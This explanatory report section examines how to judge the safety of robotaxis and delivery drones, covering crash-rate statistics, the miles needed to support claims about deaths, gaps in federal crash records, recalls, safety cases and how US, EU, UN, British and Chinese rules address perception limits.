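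### Why fewer crashes and repeated failures can both be true

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly entered closed lanes and passed stopped school buses. Most of these incidents injured nobody, so they do not raise Waymo's injury rate. The freeway incidents would be excluded even if they had caused injuries, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

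A low overall crash rate can also hide a high rate of one kind of crash. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 95 crashes through distraction, alcohol or speeding and 5 through misreading an unusual scene, while a driverless fleet has 8 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The fleet has 82 per cent fewer crashes overall but twice as many from misread scenes.

The average also combines many versions of the software. Waymo already had years of driverless experience when it released the August 2025 update that made its cars drive past school buses. A good record up to that month could not have revealed the defect.

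### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet can say little about them. If they occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 ÷ n,

which statisticians call the rule of three.

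NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026. To show a lower rate than that, a fleet would need to drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000102 ≈ 294 million miles

without a death. With the rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, from TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), the distance would be 273 million miles. Any death during the test raises the requirement:

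| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still fail this test. With a true death rate half the national one, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 294 million miles without a death.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. It must also decide which deaths to count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Perception errors may have had nothing to do with his death, but a comparison that counts human drivers' fatal crashes regardless of fault must count Waymo's the same way. For Tesla, 2 million driverless miles without a death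 would show only that the death rate is below 150 per 100 million miles, a limit about 147 times the national average.

The national rate is a rough comparison for city robotaxis because it includes freeways and motorcycles and measures people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. A fair benchmark could require more miles or fewer.

### What the records leave out

US companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. Under the current rules, set out in a 2026 NHTSA notice, they must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. The reports describe how the vehicles moved and who was hurt, but seldom which part of the system failed.

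The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical report. In July 2026 a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. Because the cyclist was seriously injured, the case entered the federal data as a Waymo crash, although nothing in the description suggests the Waymo made an error. If a Waymo had hit the cyclist because it detected them late, the report could read much the same, with no detection times or list of detected objects to show the cause.

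The data also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS first removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the reports it examined, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as driverless operation, and vice versa. Most companies also keep their mileage private, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out.

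Driver-assistance crashes are even harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 for Tesla in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths and the redactions that limit what the public can learn. A system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. Tesla has also acknowledged limits in how it labels its data, so some crashes may be missing.

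Drone records are less complete. The NTSB investigates some crashes but not others. It declined to investigate the crash of an Amazon drone that hit a cable in Waco, so the public may never learn whether the drone detected the cable. Records of the known crashes also don't include flight hours.

There is no public register of trading firms' model errors, and firms have good reason to keep their mistakes private. The details of Knight Capital's failure became public because the SEC brought a case. Regulators can trace a firm's orders, but the orders don't include the forecasts behind them, and a loss alone doesn't prove that the model was bad.

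### Recalls, permits and safety cases

After a failure, regulators can act through a recall, which for software means an update sent to every affected car. In June 2026 Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. A recall makes a company fix a known defect, but someone still has to check that the fix works.

A regulator can restrict a permit, as California did with its freeway ban, without knowing whether perception or planning failed, because the restriction keeps the cars out of dangerous conditions until the company shows that they can handle them. Regulators can also put pressure on a whole industry at once. In July 2026, NHTSA's head told companies to address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With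 Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

To prevent harm, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the developer might claim that a self-driving car never enters a closed lane, and support the claim with miss rates for different cone layouts, tests of the planner and a list of assumptions, such as how far away the signs are visible. If a car then enters a closed lane, engineers can look for the assumption or test that was wrong. Because the developer usually writes the case and chooses the evidence, the case needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

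Three standards guide this work:

- ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that misses a pedestrian in glare. Developers search for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to shrink the set of dangerous scenes, both known and unknown.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data, testing and monitoring in use.
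- UL 4600 (first published in 2020) sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It does not set a maximum crash rate or miss rate.

All three make it harder to overlook a whole category of scenes, such as fog or temporary signs, but none can guarantee that a developer has thought of every rare scene.

### What the rules require of perception

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet tests how well a driverless car perceives the road, though NHTSA plans to change this. The Office of Management and Budget lists a proposal for repeatable tests of driving skills, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. A separate rule requires automatic emergency braking that works for pedestrians in darkness,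 which would address the failures in the IIHS night tests. But NHTSA has moved to delay the rule by two years, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

Elsewhere, authorities more often demand evidence before a car goes on sale or into service:

| Rules | How they address perception limits |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | Minimum detection range, and a plan for conditions that shorten it |
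| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for driverless vehicles | The car must recognise the limits of its approved conditions, and the maker must report safety problems in use |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
| China's first Level 3 approvals, December 2025 | Specified roads and low speed limits |

The UN regulation is the most specific, requiring a car limited to 60 kilometres per hour to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car would need about 36 metres to stop. If fog shortens its detection range, the car must respond, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. Tesla's FSD falls outside this regulation because it is a Level 2 system.

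Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving cars to match a careful and competent driver, a stricter standard than the average driver Waymo uses for comparison. Regulators still have to decide how to measure that standard, and the full system is not due until 2027. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, which could produce the component-level findings that US crash reports lack. China's approach depends least on the quality of perception because it limits the conditions in which cars can drive themselves. One of the first two approved models could drive itself only in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres per hour, and the other at up to 80.

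Basic drone rules in both the US and the EU rely on a person watching the drone. The standard US rules require the pilot or an observer to keep a small drone in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. The proposed Part 108 would instead rely on technology for avoiding other aircraft. In busier airspace, drones would also have to avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The EU bars fully autonomous flight from its lowest-risk category. For riskier flights, an operator normally has to assess the dangers and show the authority how the drone will avoid other aircraft and stay within its planned area. A drone could meet the requirement to avoid other aircraft but still fail to detect a thin cable above a customer's garden, and crash as Amazon's did in Waco and Michigan.
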